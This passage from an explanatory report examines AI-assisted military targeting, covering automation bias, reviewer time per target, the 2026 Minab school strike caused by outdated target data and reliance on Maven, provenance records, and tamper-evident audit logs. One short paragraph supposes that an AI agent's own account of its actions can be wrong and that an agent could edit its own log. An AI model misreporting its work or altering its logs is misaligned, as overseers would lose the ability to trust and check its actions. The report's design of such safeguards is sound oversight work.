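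Crews may also become less alert as their system improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The AI in the maze and meal experiments was wrong in a fifth to a quarter of cases. An operator who has seen 200 correct labels in a row may well be less ready for the next mistake than any of those participants. As in the experiments, explanations can probably lead crews to accept a wrong answer, and answering first probably gives some protection, but the experiments' percentages don't carry over to crews.

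### How long a reviewer has

Central Command's figure of 1,000 targets a day would leave 86 seconds for each target only if one person checked them all. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with 20 people using Maven, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. If 20 people reviewed 1,000 targets, the time for each would depend on how the headquarters organised the work.

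| Arrangement for 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| One reviewer on duty at a time | 86 seconds |
| Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock | About 29 minutes |
| Twenty reviewers in two 12-hour shifts, so ten on duty | About 14 minutes |
| Ten on duty, with two people checking each target separately | About 7 minutes per person |
| Ten on duty, with 800 of the targets prepared in advance | 5 minutes for a prepared target, 52 minutes for a new one |

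The last row assumes that a prepared target needs only a five-minute check for changes. This saves a lot of time, but if the check doesn't cover whether the building's use has changed, the reviewer is approving a conclusion that someone else reached months or years ago.

These are upper limits, because they assume that reviewers do nothing else and that targets arrive evenly. If 100 targets arrive in one hour, ten reviewers have six minutes for each. Even so, a headquarters with 20 reviewers usually has minutes for a planned target, enough to open several sources. The cadets' seven seconds are closer to the time an air defence crew has.

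Having 14 minutes also doesn't mean using them. A reviewer who finds the first paragraph convincing may approve the target after one.

### Patriot and Lavender

The 2003 Patriot accidents killed three people on two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn write that the system's automated tracking and its equipment for telling friend from foe both failed, and that the normal practice was to default to the automated settings.

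An explanation on the screen could have made this worse. Suppose the crew had read that the system classed an aircraft as a missile because of its speed, its course and the lack of a friendly signal. That might have described the calculation accurately, and a crew with seconds to decide would probably have found it persuasive. Telling them before their shift that friendly signals sometimes failed to register would have been more useful. A different default setting would have worked even if nobody had time to read anything, though it would also have given a real missile more time to arrive.

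Making crews more suspicious of their systems in general is not a solution either. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected combatants in Gaza, is a more disputed case. Press reports in 2024 said officers spent about 20 seconds on each person it marked, and that it marked roughly 10% of them in error. The Israeli military denied this account. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post article, think the 20-second figure was probably wrong. They think the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had decided to accept.

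If the reported figures were right, 1,000 marked people would include 100 errors, and reviewers would have spent less than six hours checking all 1,000. To reduce errors to 1% of approved targets, they would have had to catch 91 of the 100 without rejecting anyone correctly marked. If they had missed 48% of the errors, as people did in the slower designs of the meal experiment, about 5% of approved targets would still have been errors. The two tasks are too different to treat that 5% as an estimate.

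If Kahn and colleagues are right instead, giving each reviewer more time might not have changed much. Once commanders decide that a certain score is good enough, a reviewer who follows the rule will also approve the errors above that score. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if standing procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with an operator's bias.

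### Designs that fit in seconds

One quick aid is to show evidence against a recommendation. Bansal and colleagues tested a version that highlighted the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was below a threshold. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but this did not make their final answers more accurate overall.

A reviewer of planned targets is in a better position, because they can send a target back without knowing what the building is. The review experiment may therefore understate how useful contrary evidence would be in a headquarters. Contrary evidence would help a Patriot crew much less, since they can't postpone a decision about an incoming missile.

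A warning about old data can be even faster to read. "Last reviewed six years ago" takes about two seconds, and the software can print it without knowing whether the entry is wrong. The closest experimental support is the maze route that turned blue, but it is weak because the blue marked a definite error, while an old date shows only that there might be one. If 600 of the day's 1,000 targets carry the same warning, reviewers will probably stop noticing it. The designers could show it only for entries that are both old and essential to the case, such as the warehouse's category.

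Forcing reviewers to pause over planned targets takes up little of their time. Thirty seconds on each of 1,000 targets adds up to a little over eight hours, out of 240 hours of reviewers' time with ten people on duty. But a reviewer could spend those 30 seconds just waiting for a button to become active. It would be better to have the reviewer do something during the pause, such as look at the image and write down what it shows before the system reveals its label. Romeo and Conti (2025), whose review Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs get people to check outputs independently.

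A headquarters could also save the longer checks for the answers the AI is least confident in. In each of Bansal and colleagues' two sets of 50 reviews, checking the 25 lowest-confidence answers would have covered seven of the AI's eight mistakes. But the researchers had first calibrated the AI's confidence on similar reviews. The same approach would have missed most of the mistakes made by the US Air Force's experimental model, which was overconfident.

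It is safer to choose cases by facts that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as an old database entry, a school or clinic nearby, or two sensors that disagree. If 100 of the 1,000 targets met one of those conditions and each got an extra half hour, the time left for the ordinary check would fall from about 14 minutes per target to about 11.

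## Tracing a recommendation to its data, and the Minab school strike

A headquarters can select old database entries for extra checks only if someone has recorded their age. A single date is not enough, because a file created this morning may contain a five-year-old judgement about a ten-year-old photograph. Provenance records list these dates separately and identify the evidence behind each claim. According to press reports, an analyst had noticed that the Minab site had changed, but the observation was in a tool that was not connected to the target database.

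### Provenance as a graph

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published a general model of provenance called PROV in 2013. PROV describes the history of a piece of data as a graph with three kinds of node. Entities are things such as an image, a database entry or a ranked list. Activities, such as reviewing an image or running a model, happen over a period of time. Agents are the people, organisations or programs that bear some responsibility for the entities and activities.

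Named links join the nodes. Five of them are enough to follow the invented warehouse back from a ranked list:

| PROV link | What it records | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| `wasGeneratedBy` | An activity produced an entity | A run of the ranking model produced the list |
| `used` | An activity took in an entity | The run took in the warehouse's database entry |
| `wasDerivedFrom` | One entity rests on another | The entry's category rests on a satellite image |
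| `wasAssociatedWith` | An agent had a part in an activity | An operator started the run |
| `actedOnBehalfOf` | One agent worked under another's authority | The operator worked for the commander |

An investigator can follow these links from the list back to the image. Staff can also follow them in the other direction. If the image turns out to show a different building, they can find every entry and list that depended on it.

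The graph doesn't show how much each input mattered to the model, which is a question for explanation methods. It also contains only what a person or program used. If nobody had opened the food wholesaler's business listing, following links backwards through the warehouse's graph would never lead to it. Finding it would require a search for everything on record about the same place, which works only if all the tools attach the same site identifier, or accurate coordinates, to their records.

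### What each data item must carry

PROV leaves most of the detail to its users. For targeting, each item needs at least a source, a date of observation, a date of last review and a list of known contradictions.

The source should be a particular image or report, not just an agency's name. Otherwise a commander may count two entries as separate evidence when both come from one photograph.

The date of observation is when a sensor or a person saw the place. A file's date is a poor guide to this, especially in the MIDB, which constantly copies data between hundreds of nodes. Anything a model or an analyst derives from an item should inherit that item's observation date. If the case for a target needs both a 2013 image and an intercepted call from last week, the case is as old as the image. If either would be enough alone, the case is as recent as the call.

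The review date needs a note of what the reviewer looked at. A reviewer may have only corrected the spelling in an entry, without comparing it with a new image to test whether it is still true.

PROV has no built-in link for contradictions, so a military system would have to add one. The link would let analysts attach a doubt to an entry they have no authority to change. Most analysts lack that authority in the MIDB.

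Old data causes errors even if sites rarely change. If a fraction *r* of military sites turns civilian each year, the share that has changed after *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ. At a hypothetical rate of one site in a thousand per year, about ten entries in a ten-year-old list of 1,000 targets would be wrong.

### The school and the strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images from 2013 show the two in one compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing CNN, reports that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Ynet's *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* adds that a watchtower was gone and that satellite images showed bright murals on the walls, mostly blue and pink. It also reports that online maps labelled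 the school and that the school had a website about its students and teachers.

The site kept changing. A clinic there got its own wall between 2022 and 2023, according to NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported*. An image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, showed people playing in the schoolyard, according to CNN as cited by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*.

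An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the school was one of more than 30 of the same name for children whose families had close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. Those ties did not make the children or their school a lawful target.

The missiles hit the school in Minab on 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war, as parents hurried to take their children home. *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a Hindustan Times summary of a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, reports that they were two Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

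Sources disagree on the death toll. Iranian state media reported 182 people killed, including at least 168 children and 14 teachers. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Amnesty's count implies 36 adults died, rather than 14. Bloomberg's figure, in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, is more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The conflict research group Airwars, which records victims' names and ages, says in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that it documented more than 100 schoolchildren killed.

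### How the old entry survived

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on how the target data failed. The analyst who noticed the changes flagged them in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it. Staff reviewed the building several times after it became a school, but nobody updated its entry. It is not publicly known whether the analyst filed a request to change the entry.

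The MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

Priorities made this worse. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer, cites officials who said the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had historically paid more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than to Iran's navy. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that shortly before the war, analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left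 many fixed sites unverified. CNN's sources said Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers to supply targets quickly. Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, although it later refilled a handful of the posts.

In the most damaging allegation, three unnamed sources told CNN that both the MIDB and MARS flagged Iranian target data as out of date and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the three said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

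Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested the optional target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

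Even the contents of the entry are uncertain. The Los Angeles Times reported that the United States had classified the building as a naval facility. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, one person said the building was on the list as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot nearby but did not know whether officials had mistaken the school for it.

Accounts of the data's age differ too. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI put the targeting data at roughly nine years out of date, and CNN's sources said more than ten. The remedy depends on which is right. A seven-year-old image would be from about 2019, when the fence had been up for at least two years, so staff would have needed to look again at the image they already had. An image from before the fence would have shown one compound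 however carefully they looked, so they would have needed a newer one.

### What the public account rests on

Satellite images support the history of the fence, and outsiders can check them. Almost everything reported about decisions inside the US military comes from unnamed officials. Several of the reports share sources. CNN's account of the ignored warnings relies on three people, and the articles by The New Arab, Straight Arrow News, Aydogan and Xinhua all repeat it. The Los Angeles Times report includes the DIA's response to questions from Bloomberg, which suggests that it is at least partly Bloomberg's reporting and not a separate confirmation.

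The Pentagon's findings would settle much of this, but it has not published them. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen's CNN report on the inquiry, again relies on unnamed sources. Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of the damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. In a third stage, the DIA would normally review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, but that review had not begun by early July. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation, which the Pentagon had announced in March, was meant to replace the DIA review.

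The officer leading that investigation, a general from outside Central Command, submitted findings in April. Central Command then withheld them, letting only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed. The US official attributed the delay to a need for further examination, because the failures went back years. But commanders were still launching strikes during the delay. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that the campaign had reached 5,500 strikes in its first 11 days, and an old entry for another site could have caused the same mistake again.

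In mid-October 2026, the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. Other officials said it had been nearly complete for several months, and unnamed sources said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Draft bills in Congress would require its release. No release had been reported by early December.

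### The graph and its missing link

The reports give enough detail to draw a rough provenance graph of the strike. Each arrow points from an item to what it came from.

```
Order to strike, 28 February 2026
   |
   |  wasDerivedFrom
   v
Approved target with coordinates
   |
   |  wasGeneratedBy
   v
Target development at Central Command, with Maven
   |
   |  used
   v
Target database entry  - - - MISSING - - ->  Analyst's note, 2019
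(military use)                               (site has changed)
   |                                            |
   |  wasDerivedFrom                            |  wasDerivedFrom
   v                                            v
Old imagery of the compound                  Later observation of the site
```

The evidence linking the coordinates to the old data comes from two people who had heard the preliminary findings. They told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA information, in a report carried by KSL as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Maven's place in the graph is based on Bloomberg's reporting. It is not established whether a model in Maven ranked the site or the software only displayed the entry.

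The left-hand side still looks complete without the missing link because every item has a source. An auditor who followed the arrows down from the order would reach a real image of a real military compound. Braga and colleagues propose measuring the fraction of recommendations with a complete chain of evidence, and this recommendation would probably have counted as a success.

Staff could have filled the gap by revising the entry in light of the note, or by leaving the entry as it was and linking the two as contradictory. Linking them is much easier because nobody has to decide which is right, and software could propose links by searching all the databases for records with nearly the same coordinates.

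### What part AI played

In the first accounts, officials and former officials mostly doubted that software was to blame. In March, officials told the New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault, and that new technology was an unlikely cause. The former officials who spoke to Albergotti blamed the people who compile target lists in peacetime. They said analysts had overlooked subtle changes in satellite images and had missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. These former officials thought AI would be unlikely to make such an error.

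That last claim is hard to assess. A model can detect a change only if somebody gives it a newer image, and the alert helps only if it reaches the people building the list. At Minab, a human analyst detected the change, but the observation had no effect.

Bloomberg's September investigation reported a larger role for AI. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry said some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed gaps in the information about the site, cuts in civilian-protection staff, and the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

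The two accounts are compatible. Old data can explain how the school got onto the list, and reliance on Maven can help explain why nobody took it off. Failing to remove it would be an error of omission, whereas most of the experiments on overreliance tested only whether people accept wrong answers.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Palantir may well be right about the division of work, but its statement leaves open whether anyone had explained that division to the people using the system. If Maven was never meant to check the age of intelligence, users needed to know that the lack of a warning did not mean the intelligence was current.

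Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether an AI system mistook a school for a military target is too narrow, because AI can amplify failures that already exist. Lawfare similarly warns that AI makes bad data produce bad results faster and on a larger scale. With the earlier invented figures, if 1% of entries are wrong, a headquarters that strikes 50 targets a day will hit a misclassified site about once every two days, and may find the cause before it hits many more. One that strikes 1,000 a day at the same error rate will hit about ten on the first day, so it has much less time to learn from its first mistake.

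Legal responsibility for the strike is a separate question from where the data failed. A UN-backed fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in the town of Lamerd, where another strike killed 22 people. The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

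### Would an explanation or a date have exposed the error?

If a model did rank the site, a faithful explanation would probably have attributed most of the score to the site's classification as a Guard facility. The explanation would have described the model accurately while stating the false classification more clearly. A commander would have seen nothing odd in it, because the Guard's navy was a high priority and there was a base next door.

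The explanation could have helped indirectly by showing that the whole case depended on one entry, which a careful reviewer would then have known to check. But many of the other targets planned for that day probably also depended on a single entry, so the explanation would not have singled out the school.

Displaying the date of the data seems more promising, since "imagery from 2013" tells the reader what might be wrong, but it may not be enough. If CNN's sources are right, commanders went ahead even though the databases already carried warnings of this kind. It isn't known how many targets had a warning, how specific the warnings were, or whether they also appeared in Maven. They may not have, which would fit Bloomberg's report that some personnel were waiting for Maven to flag old data, but this is only a guess.

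Hurried commanders might dismiss such warnings because so many could be false alarms. In the invented list of 1,000 ten-year-old entries, every target would carry a warning, but 990 would still be military sites. Those warnings won't stop many strikes unless somebody has to act on them. A warning such as "An analyst reported in 2019 that this site had changed" would be harder to dismiss, because it gives a specific reason for doubt and would apply to far fewer targets.

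Checking a recent image of the site was probably the best chance of catching the error. If the reports are accurate, the image from December 2025 showed people in the yard, and a reviewer who opened it would have had good reason to stop. At ten minutes each, checking recent images for 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or 14 people working one twelve-hour shift. That seems feasible for a planned campaign, at least where recent images already exist. The software could withhold any target with old evidence until a reviewer had opened a recent image and written down what it showed. A senior commander might still override the hold, as commanders reportedly overrode the warnings, but would have to do so for each target individually.

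After the attack came to light, a source told Bloomberg, Palantir developed tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Whether these tools would have caught the error at Minab depends on what data they can search. A tool limited to the target database might have found no inconsistency, because the contradicting note was elsewhere. A tool that compared targets with public maps, as some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times, would probably have found the school by its label.

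No test results for these tools are public, so how many outdated targets they find and how often they raise false alarms are not publicly known. The tools may also lead some personnel to check even less themselves. Before Maven had these tools, those personnel reportedly already expected it to catch old intelligence.

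## What an audit log must record, and how alteration is detected

It is not publicly known whether the databases' reported warnings about old data ever appeared on users' screens in Maven in the Minab case. Investigators could settle this in minutes with an audit log that recorded what was displayed. Protecting the log against tampering would not help them answer the question if it recorded only the commanders' approvals.

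### From a bare approval to a full record

The shortest useful log entry for a strike gives a target number, the word "approved", a time and a commander's name. An auditor could use it to confirm that someone with the right authority approved the strike. But it doesn't record what the commander relied on, so it can't help answer Corn's question of whether that reliance was reasonable.

A fuller log covers every step between the data and the decision. For the invented warehouse, it might contain the following:

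| What the log records | Question it answers | Example for the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their dates | What information did the system have, and how old was it? | An image from Tuesday; a database entry last reviewed six years ago |
| Model and software versions | Which system produced the output? | Ranking model 4.2, interface 11.0 |
| Settings | What had people told the system to show or hide? | Warnings about old data switched off |
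| Prompt and retrieved documents | What text did the language model work from? | Fifty reports and an email that mentions "the missile depot" |
| Output and confidence | What did the system produce? | First of 40 targets, with a score of 0.88 |
| Display | What could the operator see? | The category and score, with the review date off the bottom of the screen |
| Viewers and viewing times | Who saw it, and for how long? | Operator 95 seconds, legal adviser 40, commander 20 |
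| Rejected alternatives | What else could they have done? | Strike the fuel depot first; send a drone for another look |
| Approvals and overrides, with reasons | Who decided, and against what advice? | Operator dismissed a warning about a nearby clinic; commander approved |

The log must preserve the inputs as they were when the model made its recommendation. The warehouse's database entry may have a new status and date the day after the strike. An investigator who opened it then would see a different record from the one the model used.

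A model's version number is useful only if engineers can trace it to the data that produced the model. *Record-Keeping*, engineering guidance from aai-institute, recommends unique identifiers for datasets and training runs, which make this possible. In the timber lorry case, engineers could then check how many of the launchers in the training images stood beside trees.

The log needs to record what the operator's screen showed as well as what the system output, because the two can differ. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging for AI systems, mentions screenshots as a possible form of log entry. At half a megabyte each, screenshots of 1,000 approvals would take up only half a gigabyte.

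A long viewing time doesn't prove that anyone read the justification, since reviewers who know that auditors expect at least 30 seconds can leave the window open without reading. A short time is more informative, because a commander who had a 20-claim justification on screen for 20 seconds can't have checked it.

Overrides are probably the most useful log entries for investigating a disputed strike. A log that recorded each dismissed warning, who dismissed it and why would let investigators confirm or refute CNN's report about the Iranian targets without relying on anonymous sources.

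It also helps to record what people did not do. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from the European standards committee, counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. When someone approves a recommendation, the targeting software could list every linked source that nobody had opened. For the warehouse, that list might include the satellite image.

### Logging people and AI agents

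Many logging systems mainly record what the machine does. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors are "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work that people and AI do together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation and breakdowns in oversight, and proposes a minimum record of how people and the AI interact.

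The reports about Minab support this argument. If some staff expected Maven to catch old intelligence and Palantir thought that was the staff's job, every component could have worked as designed and produced a log without errors. An investigator would find the problem more easily if the log had a field for who was responsible for checking the data's age, and the field was empty.

The problem grows with AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, search databases and pass tasks to other models. An agent that builds a target folder might make 50 searches. Its choice of searches affects which evidence it finds, since "missile storage near the port" and "current tenant of this building" would return different documents. An investigator therefore needs each search, its results and the instruction that led to it. At 2 kilobytes per entry, the searches for 1,000 targets take up 100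 megabytes. Storing a 50-kilobyte document for each search adds only 2.5 gigabytes.

The software around the agent should write these entries, because a language model's own account of what it did can be wrong. For the same reason, an agent that can edit files shouldn't be able to edit its own log.

### Chaining entries together

A detailed log also gives people more reason to alter it. An operator who dismissed a warning might want to delete the entry, and a contractor might want to change a version number. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect these alterations but doesn't prevent them.

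The basic tool is a hash function, H, which turns any piece of data into a number of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash:

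hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds a number that stands for the entry, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0. After the strike, someone changes the second entry from "age warning shown" to "no warning shown", which changes its number from 45 to 46.

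| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator opens the target (12) | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2. Age warning shown (45), changed to no warning shown (46) | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, so 29 | 7 × 12 + 46 = 130, so 30 |
| 3. Commander approves (30) | 7 × 29 + 30 = 233, so 33 | 7 × 30 + 30 = 240, so 40 |

If the forger leaves the old hashes in place, the second entry no longer matches its hash of 29. If the forger recalculates them, the log is consistent again, but it now ends in 40 instead of 33. Anyone who saved the original 33 can see that the log has changed. If nobody outside the forger's reach saved it, the forgery succeeds. A log that keeps its only hashes on the same server as its entries therefore offers little protection against the people who run the server.

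Another weakness of the toy function is that the forger could restore the final hash to 33 by also changing the third entry's number from 30 to 23. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a real hash function.

If the server sends out a hash every hour, someone can still rewrite the entries logged since the last hash. At 1,000 targets a day, an hour of entries covers about 42 targets.

### Proving one entry among a million

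To check an early entry against the final hash of a chain, an investigator has to recalculate every later hash, which could mean a million steps and access to a million entries. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d,

root = H(H(a || b) || H(c || d))

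Suppose an investigator has the third entry and a trusted copy of the root. The keeper of the log supplies d and H(a || b). The investigator hashes the entry to get c, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a || b), and compares the answer with the root. If they match, the entry was in the log.

Proving one entry in the four-entry log took two supplied hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Proving one entry among a million therefore takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The investigator also doesn't need to see the other entries, which may concern targets they aren't cleared to know about.

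In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) describe a tree that grows as events arrive. They assume that the machine keeping the log may falsify it, so auditors repeatedly require the machine to prove that particular events are still there and that the current log contains everything they saw earlier, unchanged. The auditors must also compare what they are shown, because the machine could otherwise keep two logs and show different ones to different auditors.

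Speed is not much of an obstacle. Even in 2009, Crosby and Wallach measured more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second, which is fast enough to add a million events in less than ten minutes.

### False entries and missing ones

Matching hashes show that nobody has changed the entries since someone saved the hash, but the entries may have been false from the start. If a reviewer clicks "image checked" without looking at the image, the software protects that false statement as securely as a true one. The outdated classification of the Minab school could have been in an intact log for years.

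Hashes can't reveal an event that the system never logged. If two officers settle a doubt by phone, or an administrator switches logging off for ten minutes, the chain continues from the last entry and looks intact. Software can write an entry every minute even if nothing happens, so that ten missing minutes stand out. Investigators can also compare logs from separate systems. A strike in the aircraft's log with no approval in the headquarters' log would be suspicious, though neither log would show the phone call.

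Crosby and Wallach's guarantee also covers only events recorded before the logging machine was compromised, and outsiders can't tell when that happens. It assumes that the programs sending events to the log can be trusted, which may not be true. On a targeting system, one of those programs would be the operator's interface. If the interface logged a warning that it never displayed, every later check would still succeed.

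### Video, weak links and captured drones

A million log entries of 2 kilobytes each take up 2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. One video stream at 5 megabits a second takes up 54 gigabytes a day, as much as 27 million log entries. A force can therefore store almost everything its people and models write, but it has to choose which images to keep.

One compromise is to save a minute of video for each target, which takes 37.5 megabytes, or 37.5 gigabytes for 1,000 targets. Saving a one-megabyte still for each target instead would take only one gigabyte. But both would omit anything the drone filmed earlier, such as workers carrying sacks of rice into the warehouse.

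A drone may also run out of storage. It can then overwrite its oldest video and lose the start of the flight, or stop recording and perhaps lose the strike. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft doesn't prescribe either option, but requires the technical documentation to specify how the system handles failures such as a full log memory. It also notes that logging adds cost and can slow the system down, which matters more on a small drone than in a data centre.

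Forward units often have slow or broken connections. Over a link of one megabit a second, 2 gigabytes of log entries take about four and a half hours to send, and a day of video takes five days. A hash is only 32 bytes, so a drone can send one for each minute of video immediately and keep the video on board until it lands. Headquarters can then check the video against the hashes to confirm that nobody edited it after they were sent. If the drone crashes and the recorder burns, investigators cannot recover the video from the hashes. *Minimizing Bandwidth for Remote Access to Cryptographically Protected Audit Logs* (Kelsey and Schneier, 1999) also deals with reducing the data that two machines must exchange to verify log entries.

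An enemy may capture the recorder intact. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect the entries written before capture. The recorder and a trusted machine at headquarters start with the same secret key. The recorder uses the key to encrypt and authenticate one entry, hashes the key to make the next one, and erases the old key. An enemy who captures the recorder after entry 500 finds key 501 but can't work backwards to the earlier keys, so they can't read the first 500 entries or change them without detection. They can still forge entries from 501 onwards or destroy the recorder.

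The method protects headquarters from an enemy, but headquarters can calculate every key from the first one, so it could rewrite every entry without an outside investigator detecting it. Later designs use digital signatures, which let people check entries without being able to forge them. When investigating a suspected unlawful strike, it is safer to distrust whoever keeps the log, as Crosby and Wallach do. A force that wants outsiders to believe its logs should regularly send the hashes to someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general.

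### Clocks, secrecy and other people's logs

Whether a strike was reckless can depend on the order of two events, and logs can show the wrong order if their clocks disagree. Suppose the headquarters log shows that the commander approved a strike at 14:03:10, and the drone's log shows children entering the yard at 14:03:30. The commander seems to have had no warning. But if the drone's clock was 40 seconds fast, the children entered at 14:02:50, 20 seconds before the approval.

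Under the ISO/IEC draft, developers should justify the accuracy and precision of their timestamps. A drone could also record the difference between its clock and headquarters' clock whenever the two are in contact. Hashes can help show the order of entries. If the drone includes the latest hash from headquarters in its own next entry, that entry must have been made after the hash, even if the clocks disagree. This works only while the drone and headquarters can communicate.

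A log that includes an intercepted call may need the same classification as the call, which could prevent the lawyer or investigator who needs the log from reading any of it. The force could keep a separate log for each classification level and store only a hash of each secret entry in the lower one. An investigator without access would then know that an entry had been withheld and could ask a cleared colleague to check it. The designers should add a random number to each secret entry before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess short entries, such as "approved" or "rejected", and test each guess against the hash. This approach doesn't help if an entry is so sensitive that even its existence is secret.

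Parts of the record may also belong to contractors, or to an ally that supplied an image. If each keeps its own log, the investigator needs a shared identifier to connect the logs and a right to see them all. A force can require both in its contract with a company before buying the system. Getting both from an ally after a strike that killed civilians is likely to be harder, since the ally may not want to reveal its sources or its part in the strike.

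### The flight recorder as a model

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and other autonomous systems should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record what the robot sensed and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could later work out why it acted as it did.

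Winfield also led work on IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 separately for groups such as users and accident investigators. A buyer can therefore require a high level for investigators without requiring operators to read the same detail during an attack.

A flight recorder is a better model for a drone's audit log than for a headquarters' log. An aircraft's recorder is in one sturdy box, typically keeps the last 25 hours of flight data, and covers most of what investigators need from the machine. At Minab, a recorder on the missile or in Maven could have held every detail of the final day and still not contained the analyst's note from 2019.

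Militaries may find aviation's institutions harder to copy than its equipment. Accident investigators are usually separate from the airline and can demand the flight recorder, but Central Command was able to withhold the investigating general's findings about its own strike.

### What the logging standards ask for

The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is close to completion. National standards bodies voted on the draft between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had just reached the final draft stage. DIN, the German standards body, now cites it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 in *Artificial intelligence* but still lists the European version as a final draft.

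The 2025 draft describes many possible entries, including inputs, outputs, errors, user overrides and handovers between AI systems. Developers choose which events to log by assessing the risks. This is sensible for a standard that covers everything from chatbots to factories, but two targeting systems could both follow it and keep very different records. The draft also acknowledges that developers can't fully know what to log until the system is running. Developers of a targeting system might find out only during a war, so exercises should include a mock investigation in which someone tries to explain a bad strike from the logs alone.

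According to Smith, the international standard provides the technical basis and a separate European standard connects it to the law. The European standard is the CEN draft, which went out for comment in May 2026. It defines traceability under the law narrowly, as logs that let an authority or the provider verify that the system was working like the version on the market and within its intended purpose. A system that correctly displayed an outdated database entry would pass this check.

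### Article 12 and the military exclusion

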